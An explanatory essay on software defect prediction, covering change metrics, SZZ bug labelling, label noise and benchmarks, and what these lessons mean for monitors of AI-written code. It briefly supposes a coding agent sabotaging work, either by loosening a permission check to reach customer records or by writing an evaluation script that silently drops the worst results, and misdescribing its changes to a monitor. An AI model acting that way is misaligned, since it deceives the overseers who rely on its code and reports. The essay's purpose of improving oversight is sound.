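# Lessons from software defect prediction for monitoring AI-written code

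## What defect predictors and code monitors do

Researchers in software defect prediction, a branch of software engineering, train statistical models to estimate where a program's bugs are likely to be. Such a model, called a *defect predictor*, takes in facts about a file or a code change and outputs a score for how likely that code is to contain a bug. A *code monitor* is an automated system that similarly scores AI-written code, or the steps of the coding agent that wrote it, for risk and flags some of it for review. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. People use defect predictors and code monitors because they don't have time to check everything.

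### An example of each

Suppose the programmers of a payments system submit 200 changes in a week, and the testers have time to examine 40 of them properly. The company has trained a predictor on its past changes and a record of which ones turned out to contain bugs. A change that adds 600 lines across twelve files might get a risk score of 0.7, while one that corrects a typo in an error message might get 0.02. The testers examine the highest-scoring changes first and continue until the week ends. Researchers call this *just-in-time prediction* because the predictor scores each change when a programmer submits it. Other predictors score whole files before a release.

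A defect predictor directs testers to the parts of the code most likely to contain bugs, but it does not find the bugs themselves. This is useful because bugs cluster. In *Retrospective*, which looks back on a 2007 paper that gave the field its standard baseline, Menzies (2025) argues that because quality assurance budgets are finite and thorough methods are slow, it makes economic sense to aim those methods at the most defect-prone code. Some companies have done so. Menzies reports that at one telecommunications firm, the models predicted 87% of code defects and cut inspection effort by 72%, while defects found after release fell by 44%.

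Suppose a coding agent is asked to add an export button to a customer database, and it proposes four changes. Before any of them is merged into the shared code from which the company builds its product, a monitor reads and scores all four. Three get low scores and are merged. The fourth also loosens a permission check unrelated to the export button, so the monitor gives it a high score and an engineer reviews it.

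Monitors of roughly this kind are already in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's codebase for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. A team that rents its coding agent from someone else could do something similar. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) studies the case where a team cannot inspect the workings of its agent but can run a second, freely downloadable model over the agent's output to pick out changes worth another look.

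### How much code AI writes

The second example would have been unusual a few years ago. As of May 2026, by Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. The 80% figure includes only lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

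AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the percentage no longer relevant. The company now tracks productivity and quality instead.

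These are two AI developers, and the share of AI-written code in the rest of the industry is harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside two surveys. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 979 respondents estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In the other survey, 67% of 200 US technology managers put their organization's share between 51% and 75%, but they came from larger companies that already used AI for software engineering. The surveys and the Google figure cover different people and define AI's contribution differently, so their average would not be a meaningful estimate.

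Public code repositories let researchers measure the use of coding agents without relying on developers' estimates of their own work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one. Commits (recorded code changes) that agents helped with were also larger than those humans wrote alone. Adoption goes further in newly created projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a large proportion of the projects in its sample were built almost entirely by agents.

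Such counts are too low because many agents leave no signature. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. Searching for the agent's own account, the method most adoption studies rely on, found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. A company that monitored only changes submitted from an agent's account could therefore miss most of what its agents write.

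The volume of code has also grown. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But reviewers still have to read those lines, and Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

If agents only made honest mistakes, checking their code would be ordinary quality assurance on a large scale. *AI control* refers to safety measures meant to limit the damage an AI system could do even if it is working against its operators. A code monitor is one such measure. It checks an agent's changes before they enter the codebase and selects some for closer scrutiny.

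### Four measures from one table

Whether a detector is any good is a matter of counting. Take 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are defective. The *base rate*, the share of bad cases before any detector comes into it, is then 10%. A detector scores all 1,000 changes and flags those above some cut-off. Suppose the result (the numbers are invented) looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
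|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A table of this form is a *confusion matrix*. Three of the four measures are simple fractions of its cells:

- *Recall* is the share of bad cases that the detector flags: 60 / 100 = 60%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags: 90 / 900 = 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad: 60 / 150 = 40%.

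Recall is the share of defects that the detector catches, here 60%, so a manager can use it to estimate how many defects get past. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here two in five, so a reviewer can use it to judge how often checking an alarm will be worthwhile. Precision depends on the base rate of bad changes, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. The same detector will therefore have lower precision where bad changes are rarer, as sabotage presumably is.

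Plain accuracy, the share of all changes that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide to how well it works. This detector is right on 870 of 1,000 changes, or 87%, but one that never flagged anything would score 90%.

All of these numbers change with the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the detector might flag 80 of the defective changes along with 270 clean ones, which would raise recall to 80% and reduce precision to 23%. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

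The table limits the AUC to between 0.54 and 0.96. Pairing each of the 100 defective changes with each of the 900 clean ones gives 90,000 pairs. In 60 × 810 = 48,600 pairs, the defective change is above the cut-off and the clean one is below it, so the pair is ordered correctly. In 40 × 90 = 3,600 pairs, the order is wrong. In the remaining 37,800, both changes are on the same side of the cut-off, so their order depends on their individual scores. The AUC is 48,600 / 90,000 = 0.54 if none of these remaining pairs are ordered correctly and 86,400 / 90,000 = 0.96 if all of them are. If two-thirds are, it is (48,600 + 25,200) / 90,000 = 0.82.

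That is a wide range for a single table. Conversely, a reviewer cannot tell from an AUC of 0.82 how many false alarms to expect on a given day.

Published results often give only one of these measures. The telecommunications firm's 87% is a recall. Anthropic also reported a recall, after running its automated reviewer over past changes and finding that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. The two figures aren't a fair comparison of the tools, because the bugs in Anthropic's analysis had already reached production and probably included few easy catches. Neither recall comes with a false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many false alarms came with the catches. (A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%.) Some studies combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. It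 is 0.48 in the table above, and Menzies gives 0.68 for a predictor that Samsung Electronics used on its programming interfaces.

### A bug, a security weakness and sabotage

The table's row for "defective" changes covers three different things, and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about the others.

An *accidental bug* is a mistake that makes the program do something its author did not intend, such as adding up the wrong column in a report or crashing in leap years. People tend to discover these bugs eventually because the program goes wrong while they are using it. Defect predictors have mostly targeted bugs of this kind.

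A *security weakness* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, though the program may work perfectly for everyone else. The standard example is SQL injection, where a program pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command, so a visitor who types the right input can read the whole database. Wiryadi distinguishes two catalogues that security researchers keep: CWEs are types of flaw, such as SQL injection, and CVEs are disclosed vulnerabilities in particular pieces of software. AI-written code can contain such flaws without anyone intending harm. Wiryadi cites audits that found at least one security weakness in 24% to 29% of AI-generated Python and JavaScript snippets. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found that the pass rate on its security tests stayed at 56%.

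*Sabotage* is a harmful flaw or action that the author introduces knowingly and against the user's intent. It need not involve a security weakness. For example, an agent asked to test a new model for dangerous behavior could write an evaluation script that silently drops the worst results. The script would run without an error, and no attacker could exploit it.

Whether a flaw is sabotage depends on the author's intent, which the code may not show. If the agent that loosened a permission check misread the function, the change is an accidental bug that is also a security weakness. If it loosened the check to get at the customer records later, the same line is sabotage. A monitor that reads the line might catch it in both cases without being able to tell which case it is. The difference hardly matters for the decision to merge, since nobody wants the line either way. It matters a great deal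 afterward, because an engineer can simply fix an accidental bug, while sabotage puts everything else the agent has written in doubt.

It also limits what a test result can support. Anthropic's one-third figure was measured on bugs behind incidents, so it doesn't measure how well the same reviewer would catch sabotage.

### The parts of a detector

Whatever its target, each of these detectors has the same six parts, and any one part can fail while the other five work.

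1. **Inputs.** A predictor may read the size of a change or the history of a file. Some code monitors read only what the agent produced: its code, its actions and, where available, its written reasoning. Others read the numerical states that a model computes while it writes or reads code.
2. **Labels.** These are the recorded answers, defective or clean, sabotaged or honest, that people use to train and test the detector. Someone has to decide each one, and a detector trained on wrong answers learns them too.
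3. **Testing.** The detector has to face cases it has not seen. If information slips into the test that it would not have in real use, the score comes out too high.
4. **Transfer to new code.** A detector that works on one company's code from last year may do worse on another company's code, or on the output of a newer agent.
5. **The alarm threshold.** Someone has to choose the cut-off, and the choice depends on how many alarms the reviewers can get through.
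6. **Use by reviewers.** A correct flag does nothing if the engineer dismisses it.

Defect prediction has been through all six, largely in public. Menzies and a colleague set up the PROMISE project, which collected hundreds of data sets for others to reuse, and the 2007 paper came with its data and scripts so that anyone could try to improve on its results. Menzies reports that by 2018, a fifth of the leading papers in one of the field's main journals used data from the project's first decade. Such heavy reuse helps researchers find one another's mistakes, but it also makes the data less useful for new work. Menzies now calls the late phase of such a collection "a graveyard of progress", and the journal *Automated Software Engineering* turns away papers that rely on data sets he collected in 2005. For people building monitors, this decline is at least as useful to study as the field's successes,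 because monitor research also relies on shared test sets and is much earlier in the cycle.

Some lessons from defect prediction carry over to code monitoring better than others. The arithmetic of false alarms is the same whether the scores come from a small regression model or a large language model, and wrong labels are a problem for both. Findings about inputs carry over less reliably, because a language model takes the code itself as input, while classic predictors used a few dozen counts. The comparison is weakest for the code's author, because the programmers whose bugs filled the defect data sets were generally not trying to hide them, as an AI might.

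## What a defect predictor reads, and why simple models do well

A classic defect predictor takes as input a row of numbers that measure a file or change, such as how many lines it adds or how often its author has worked on that part of the program. Newer predictors take in the code itself, but they often haven't done better.

### From a change to a score

A standard choice of model is *logistic regression*, which turns the measures of a change into a score between 0 and 1:

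p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measure and each b is a weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded labels of past changes, defective or clean, most probable. Scoring a new change then takes a few multiplications.

Take a predictor with only two measures, lines added and files touched, and with these invented weights:

z = −3.9 + 0.5 × ln(lines added) + 0.6 × ln(files touched)

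The logarithms stop a few very large changes from dominating the fit. The payments team's typo correction adds one line to one file, so both logarithms are 0, z = −3.9 and p = 1 / (1 + e^3.9) = 0.02. The change that adds 600 lines across twelve files has z = −3.9 + 0.5 × 6.40 + 0.6 × 2.48 = 0.79, which gives p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.79) = 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.5, the predictor flags the large change and passes the typo correction.

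An engineer can check such a model by reading it. Doubling the lines added always raises z by 0.35, which multiplies the odds of a bug by about 1.4. Nothing in the formula depends on what the lines do, so 600 lines of careful, tested code score the same as 600 lines of nonsense.

### Static and process measures

*Static code measures* describe properties of the code as it stands, such as its length or its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it). In the 1990s researchers argued at length about which of these measures was best. Menzies, Greenwald and Frank tested this in 2007 on records of NASA software. They trained predictors on about three dozen static measures and discarded any that did not improve the result. Menzies recounts that two or three measures remained for each data set, and that no single measure remained for most of the data sets. Later reviewers found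 repeated rows and other faults in the shared NASA data.

So no measure was best in general. The predictors still did much better than the baselines of the time, and those using several measures beat those using one. This was evidence against critics who thought static measures were useless because most just stood in for the number of lines of code. Later work on single changes showed that these critics were closer to right than the 2007 result suggested.

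*Process measures* describe how code was developed, such as how many people have edited a file, how much of it has changed recently (its *churn*), and how experienced the author is. Much of the early evidence favored them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Graves and colleagues in which measures such as a file's past defects predicted bugs better than cyclomatic complexity did. Moser and colleagues found process measures at least as good as code measures on Eclipse, a programming tool. In Kamei's earlier work, process measures outperformed code measures by a factor of 2.6 when the comparison accounted for the effort of reviewing code.

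One likely reason is that static measures change little between releases. A file that nobody edits keeps the same length and complexity, so a static predictor gives it the same score. *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) reports that in six Java projects, between 24% and 68% of the files in a new release were identical to their previous versions. Recent churn does change from release to release, and it shows where people have just been working and may have made mistakes. Process measures also add facts that a file's text lacks, such as whether one person wrote it or nine people patched it last month.

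Some of these measures are harder to apply when an agent writes the code. A developer's experience is usually a count of their previous changes. For an agent, the count could include changes made by that version of the model, by every version, or by the engineer whose account it used, and none of these obviously measures skill. Churn and file history should transfer better, since they describe the code's past and can be computed whoever the author is.

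### Fourteen measures of a change

Kamei and colleagues applied these ideas to just-in-time prediction on a large scale. They collected more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects and computed 14 measures for each change:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems touched; directories touched; files touched; how evenly the edit is spread over the files (entropy) |
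| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; length of the files before the change |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug |
| History | Developers who edited these files before; average time since the files' last edits; number of distinct changes that made those last edits |
| Experience | The author's earlier changes; the same, weighted toward recent ones; the same, within the subsystems touched |

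Most of these are simple counts or averages, but entropy and recent experience need a formula. Suppose a change edits 30 lines in one file, 20 in another and 10 in a third. The files' shares of the edited lines, pₖ, are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ = 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3 = 1.58, gives 0.92, which means the edit is spread almost evenly. Recent experience is the sum of the author's earlier changes, each weighted by 1 / (n + 1), where n is the change's age in years. Someone with three changes this year, four last year and three the year before scores 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

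The team fitted a logistic regression to each project, after dropping measures that largely duplicated others, and flagged every change that scored above 0.5. On average, recall was 64%, precision 34% and accuracy 68%. About 20% of changes in the open-source projects introduced a bug, so flagging nothing there would have given a higher accuracy of 80%. The predictor looks more useful in daily terms. An average open-source project had 9.4 changes a day, 1.9 of them bad, and the predictor flagged 3.4, of which 1.3 were bad. The other 2.1 led to unnecessary reviews, which is a small amount of extra work for catching two-thirds of the bad changes.

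The scores overstated the probability that a change was bad, though. Because bad changes were rare, the team randomly discarded clean ones from the training data until there were equal numbers of each. With a true base rate of 20%, this means keeping one clean change in four, which inflates the odds fourfold, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of about 20%. A code monitor trained on equal numbers of honest and sabotaged changes would overstate risk in the same way, but by much more, since real sabotage is presumably far rarer than ordinary bad changes.

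The number of files touched and the relative amount of code added tended to raise the risk in both kinds of project. Other measures were less dependable. In the open-source projects, changes to recently edited files were riskier, while in two of the five commercial projects the reverse was true. More experienced authors introduced bugs less often in three projects and more often in three others. (Teams may give their best people the hardest parts.)

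The models relied on size, and the bad changes they missed tended to touch few files. When the team ranked changes by score and stopped after 20% of all modified lines, the biggest changes came first and used up the limit. The review would have covered only 5% of the bad changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% if changes had been picked at random. A second model, which the team trained to predict bugs per modified line, would have covered 35%.

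### Neural networks against a count of lines

DeepJIT and CC2Vec are neural networks designed to learn their own measures instead of using hand-picked ones. DeepJIT passes the commit message (the author's note on what the change does) through one network and the changed code through another, then combines the results into a score. CC2Vec adds a network that summarizes the added code and the deleted code separately, building up from lines to blocks to files, and compares the two summaries. In its original test, on about 37,000 changes from two projects, CC2Vec's AUC was more than 7% higher than DeepJIT's.

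In *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gathered 310,370 changes from six projects and repeated the comparison. For the main test, they took three years of changes from each project, trained the models on the earlier 80% and tested them on the rest. They also tested their own model, a logistic regression that used only the number of lines added.

| Predictor | Input | Mean AUC |
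|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Lines added | 0.725 |
| DeepJIT | Commit message and code changes | 0.707 |
| CC2Vec with DeepJIT | The same, plus summaries of added and deleted code | 0.706 |
| Deep belief network (an older neural network) | Classic measures | 0.685 |
| Logistic regression | Kamei's 14 measures | 0.673 |

The newer networks won on two of the six projects, Eclipse Platform and Go. On the other four, the line count won.

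When the only input is the number of added lines, logistic regression with a positive weight ranks changes by size, because more added lines always means a higher score. AUC depends only on the ranking, so sorting the changes by added lines would also give an AUC of 0.725, without any training data.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the published DeepJIT program replaced the code in each changed file with the same fixed phrase, up to a limit of ten. The part of the network that received these phrases was in effect counting files. When the team used the real code, as the DeepJIT paper had described, mean AUC on the two original projects fell from 0.77 to 0.74. CC2Vec's summary of the code, used alone, scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

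Predicting from the commit message alone scored 0.69, almost as high as predicting from the file count. Some of the words that raised a change's score, such as "task-number" in one project, marked it as a bug fix or a new feature, and both kinds of change are riskier than average. These words are valid evidence when programmers describe their work honestly, but a code monitor that relies on them depends on the agent describing its own change honestly too.

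Surprisingly, a model using 14 measures, including lines added, did worse than one using lines added alone. The two scored about the same within the training period (0.721 and 0.724), so the other measures seem to have made predictions worse only on later changes, where weights fitted to the past no longer held and the simpler model had just one weight that could be wrong.

*JITLine* (2021) presents a simpler and faster predictor and raises another objection to CC2Vec, which trains on the whole data set, including unlabelled test changes that would not exist yet in real use. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) lists JITLine among several studies suggesting that models built on simple measures can outperform deep learning.

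### Reversing the change

DeepJIT and CC2Vec predate the use of *code language models* for this task, which are networks trained on large amounts of source code before they are trained on defects. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which such models consistently beat both older networks. That is a low bar, given how the older networks compared with a line count. Nam's team wanted to know whether the newer models respond to what a change does or only to surface cues, such as which words appear in it.

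The researchers first built a data set with more reliable labels than usual, using changes to single functions in 22 large C and C++ projects. A change counted as defective if developers later reverted it and a language model, asked three times, judged each time that the revert was due to a defect. A change counted as clean if developers later edited the same function and there was no sign of trouble. The data set has 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the defective ones by hand and found 92 labels correct.

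The team then trained four models on these changes and tested them on altered inputs. Suppose a programmer replaces `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);`, so that the program checks a pointer before using it. Swapping the added and deleted lines turns this into a change that removes the check. A model that had learned what such edits mean should then give a much higher risk score.

Nam's team altered the inputs to two of the four models, CodeBERT and Qwen2.5, in four ways. They put "changed" markers on random lines, swapped the old and new versions of the function, reversed the tags for added and deleted lines, and swapped the blocks of added and deleted code. F1 barely changed, and the largest fall was 0.0126, for Qwen2.5 with reversed tags. Reversing the tags lowered the F1 of CodeBERT, the best of the four models, from 0.395 to 0.392. The team concluded that the models were relying on surface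 cues.

That conclusion is probably right for CodeBERT but less certain for Qwen2.5. Two of the alterations, the random markers and the swapped blocks, were present in both training and testing, so the models could have learned to ignore the scrambled signal. The models also had little skill to lose. About 24% of the changes were defective, so flagging every change would have given an F1 of 0.38. CodeBERT's best F1 was 0.40, and Qwen2.5's was 0.35.

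CodeBERT's precision was 31%, against a base rate of 23.6%, and it did not change when the tags were reversed, so whatever CodeBERT had learned did not depend on which lines were new. Reversing the tags lowered Qwen2.5's precision from 25.8% to 24.3% at about the same recall, which removed most of its advantage over flagging at random. Qwen2.5 apparently made some use of the direction of a change, but it was not very good at the task.

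The largest model tested, a version of Qwen2.5, has seven billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the far larger models behind today's coding agents. But anyone with a code monitor can easily reuse the method by reversing the added and deleted lines in the monitor's test cases and checking whether the scores change.

### What a monitor has to beat

Menzies recommends testing every sophisticated method against a simple one, and reports that few people do. A review of 229 software engineering papers that used large language models found that only 13 compared the models with any other approach.

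The obvious simple baselines for a code monitor are the number of lines added, the number of files changed, and a keyword search for sensitive matters such as permissions and passwords. They are especially useful when researchers test a monitor on sabotage they planted themselves. An agent given a hidden task as well as its assigned one may well write a longer change than an agent given only the assigned task. Sorting by lines added would then separate the two quite well, and a monitor with an AUC of 0.8 might be detecting only length. Researchers can run the baseline on the same cases, at the same false-positive rate, to see how many more cases of sabotage the monitor catches.

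But some bad changes don't show up in any count. Zeng and colleagues describe one in Gerrit, a code review tool, where a developer replaced a call that fetched all of a database's references with a variable that sometimes held only part of them. The edit was one line long, and nobody discovered the problem for two years. The permission check that the agent loosened in the customer database could easily be a one-line edit too. Sorting changes by lines added would put both near the bottom of the list. To catch them, a monitor has to work out what the changed line does, which may need a large model. Menzies allows for such exceptions. He thinks tools that generate code probably do need a large model.

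Hesamolhokama and colleagues compared trained predictors of defects in whole files with a simple baseline that gives each file the label it had in the previous release and calls every new file clean. The baseline roughly matched the trained predictors on F1 (0.73 against 0.72 for the best of them on Lucene, a text search library), although the best trained models ranked files better by AUC. But copying old labels can never catch a bug that has just appeared in a clean file. The team then had four language-model agents debate the Lucene files. One analyzed the edit, one argued for a label, one attacked the argument and one decided. The agents caught 52% of the newly defective files, or about 13 out of 25, while leading language models given a single prompt each caught at most one.

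The debate also wrongly flagged 29% of the edited files that had been clean and stayed clean. Lucene had about 860 such files, so at that rate the debate would raise about 250 false alarms alongside its 13 catches. Its F1 score was 0.51, much worse than the 0.73 from copying old labels, even though copying would have missed all 25 files.

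## Where the labels come from and how they go wrong

Developers don't record bugs when they introduce them, so researchers have to work out afterward which changes introduced bugs. They usually do this from a project's records of its repairs, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong, so the labels used to train and test defect predictors have the same faults. Code monitors mostly get their labels in other ways, which lead to different errors.

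### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Most data sets for just-in-time prediction get their labels from SZZ, a method that takes its name from the initials of its inventors. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, start from a repaired bug and trace the repaired lines back to whoever last touched them. Suppose the payments company requires approval for payments of 10,000 or more, and its records look like this:

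| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 10 | Change A adds the rule as `if amount > 10000: hold(payment)` |
| April 3 | A user reports bug 512: a payment of exactly 10,000 went through without approval |
| April 7 | Change B adds a log message on the next line |
| April 12 | Change C, "Fixed bug 512", replaces `>` with `>=` and rewords the log message |

SZZ then takes four steps:

1. **Find a fix.** The message of change C mentions a bug number, and the bug database lists bug 512 as fixed.
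2. **List the lines that the fix altered or deleted.** Here they are the rule and the log message.
3. **Look up which change last touched each line before the fix.** Version-control programs have a command for this, which Git calls `blame`. It returns A for the rule and B for the log message.
4. **Drop any change that came after the bug report.** Change B came four days too late to have caused bug 512, so only A remains.

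The data set then labels A as defective. Changes that no fix leads back to count as clean.

If a change on March 2 only renames `amount` to `total` throughout the program, it becomes the last change to have touched the rule. SZZ then wrongly labels the rename as the change that introduced the bug, and A as clean. Later variants of SZZ try to detect and ignore renames, moved code and formatting edits.

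SZZ also fails when a fix only adds lines, because it then has no old line to trace. Suppose the coding agent working on the customer database had deleted the permission check. The repair would put the check back without changing any existing line, and the commit that deleted it would still be labeled clean. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 small artificial histories in which the bug-introducing commits were known. In 14 of these histories, the fix repaired an omission or deletion only by adding code, and no configuration identified any commit as the cause.

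Tracing individual symbols instead of whole lines helps in some cases and hurts in others. In one history, two changes each introduced half of a faulty condition, and a symbol-level tool found both. But when a fix changed `return locked;` to `return !locked;`, the same tool had nothing to trace because the fix only inserted an exclamation mark.

### How often SZZ blames the right change

SZZ is hard to check because outside researchers often can't tell which change caused a bug. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) relied on what developers wrote in their commit messages. They searched 19.6 million commits on GitHub for messages in which someone fixing a bug named the change that introduced it, such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". Two people checked each of the 3,585 candidates, and 1,930 passed.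 The researchers then tested SZZ variants on the 1,115 of these fixes that were in eight common programming languages.

| Variant | Which changes it blames | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | Every change that last touched a repaired line | 69% | 39% |
| AG-SZZ | The same, ignoring comments and formatting | 60% | 45% |
| L-SZZ | Only the largest candidate | 45% | 52% |
| R-SZZ | Only the latest candidate | 57% | 66% |

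These figures leave out step 4, the date check, because most of the fixes had no bug report. For the 129 that had one, the date check raised R-SZZ's precision from 64% to 67%.

About six in ten of the changes that the original method flagged as the cause of a bug were not the cause, and it missed three in ten of the changes that were. It may do even worse on ordinary bugs, because developers probably name the change that caused a bug more often when that change is easy to find. Nam and colleagues cite a separate study by Herbold and colleagues, in which about half of the flagged changes had been flagged correctly.

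If errors on this scale were random, they would limit any predictor's score. With a precision of 39%, 61% of the pairs that AUC compares would contain a clean change mislabeled as defective. If every clean label were right, a perfect predictor would order 39% of the pairs correctly and could only guess on the other 61%, so its AUC would be 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.70. Yet counting added lines scored 0.725 in Zeng and colleagues' comparison.

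Either the labels in that comparison were better than the original SZZ would produce, or the errors are not random. There is good reason to suspect the latter, because a change that rewrites 600 lines has 600 chances to be the last one to touch a line that somebody later repairs, even if it only reformatted them. Śliwerski's team found that the Eclipse changes SZZ labeled as introducing bugs touched roughly three times as many files as other changes. Large changes probably do contain more bugs, but part of that difference could come from the method, and a predictor that learned to flag large changes would then get credit for matching wrong labels as well as for finding real bugs.

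### Reports that aren't bugs and fixes nobody recorded

SZZ also relies on bug reports describing actual bugs. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, spent 725 hours checking 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else. Some were requests for new features or code cleanups. One report to the Tomcat web server project was about a setting that had no effect, and the fix was a spelling correction in the documentation.

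The person who files a report chooses its category, often without knowing the code, and many tracking systems select "bug" by default. Developers rarely correct the category afterward. When the researchers traced the reports to source files, they found that an average of 39% of the files marked defective had never had a bug, with a range of 21% to 70% across the five projects. A predictor trained on such labels partly learns to predict where people add features.

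Other bugs never enter the data because nobody noted which change fixed them. Śliwerski's team could link only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% of those in Mozilla to a change. These gaps can mislead a predictor if the linked bugs aren't typical of the rest. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) compares the linked bugs to the respondents in a telephone poll before the 1948 US presidential election, when telephone owners were mostly wealthy. If experienced developers are more careful about recording bug numbers, their bugs will be overrepresented in the data, and a predictor may wrongly associate experience with a higher risk of bugs. This could be one reason why Kamei's measures of experience were associated with higher risk in some projects and lower risk in others.

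Bird's team found strong statistical evidence that the linked bugs differed from the others. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, write that severe bugs were linked less often. They also found bias even in a commercial project with nearly ideal records. Researchers can compare linked and unlinked bugs because the database lists both, but they can't do the same for the changes that caused the bugs, because without a recorded fix nobody knows which changes those were.

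It is less clear how much these problems harm predictors. Tantithamthavorn (2017) found that mislabeled reports did not reduce the precision of defect predictors, and concluded that researchers can rely on models trained on noisy data. But precision doesn't measure how many defects a predictor misses. Preliminary results in a blog post, *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (2012), also suggested that biased records made little difference to predictors that give only a yes-or-no answer. A model trained on thousands of cases can average out scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that follow a pattern, such as wrongly blaming large changes.

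### Clean until someone finds the bug

Even a project with perfect records can't label a bug that nobody has found yet, so a buggy change counts as clean until someone finds the bug. Researchers call the delay before a change's true label becomes known *verification latency*.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pytest, a testing tool for Python. A contributor changed the tool to recognize a virtual environment, which is a folder of packages belonging to one project, by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed its tests and a review. But environments made with conda, a popular package manager, didn't have that file, so Pytest was running tests that belonged to other people's packages. Nobody reported the problem for 23 days. A predictor trained during that time would have treated the change as an example of good work.

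One dataset contains 212 pairs of changes in which the second fixed a defect introduced by the first. The median gap between them was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215. Most of that time probably passes before anyone notices the defect, since the median bug in Django, a web framework, took only 5.3 days to go from report to fix. If a team found its defects at the same pace as in the 212 pairs, at least half of its defective changes from the past 88 days would still be labeled clean today. The real delays are probably longer, because the pairs include only defects that someone found.

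Code may be labeled clean only because few people run it. *Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011) compared software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and found that a package's popularity limits how many defects people report in it. A script that an agent wrote for three colleagues may get a clean label for the same reason.

If a team waits six months before counting a change as clean, its labels are more reliable, but the predictor can't be trained on changes from the latest six months, and the team may have switched to a different coding agent in that time.

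### What agents miss while doing the task

Patel's team turned the 212 pairs into a benchmark, Foresight-SWE, to test whether coding agents would avoid introducing the defects. They started with 11,609 candidate pairs from 35 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Where no developer had named the faulty change, the team used SZZ to find it, then asked a language model whether that change had introduced the flaw or only moved it. The tests that came with each repair also had to fail after the faulty change and pass after the repair. This left 492 pairs, from which the team drew the 212.

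Each agent received the code as it stood before the first change and a description of the task, with no hint of the later defect. The team ran one set of tests for the task and another for the defect. On average, the eleven models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 24.5% of cases. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed 92.0% of the tasks but did both in 20.8% of cases.

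In one task, the agent had to change the point at which a Python library calls a user's function on the fields of a class. Users often supplied a function whose output can be read only once. In the new order, the library reads that output twice and gets nothing the second time. All eleven models failed this case, though a one-line change fixes it.

A human developer made the original mistake in all 212 cases. Those developers' own changes would score zero, so the low scores don't mean that agents do worse than people. Every task in the benchmark also contains a known trap, so 14.8% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

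The agents could usually repair the defects once they knew about them. Given a description of the defect, five of the models fixed it in 91.2% of cases. Without one, the same five completed the task and avoided the defect in only 19.9%. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompted agents had only one thing to do, and 125 of the 212 repairs were easy. But the unprompted agents passed only 27.6% of the tests for the later defect on average, whether or not they had finished the original task, so most of the difficulty is in noticing the problem.

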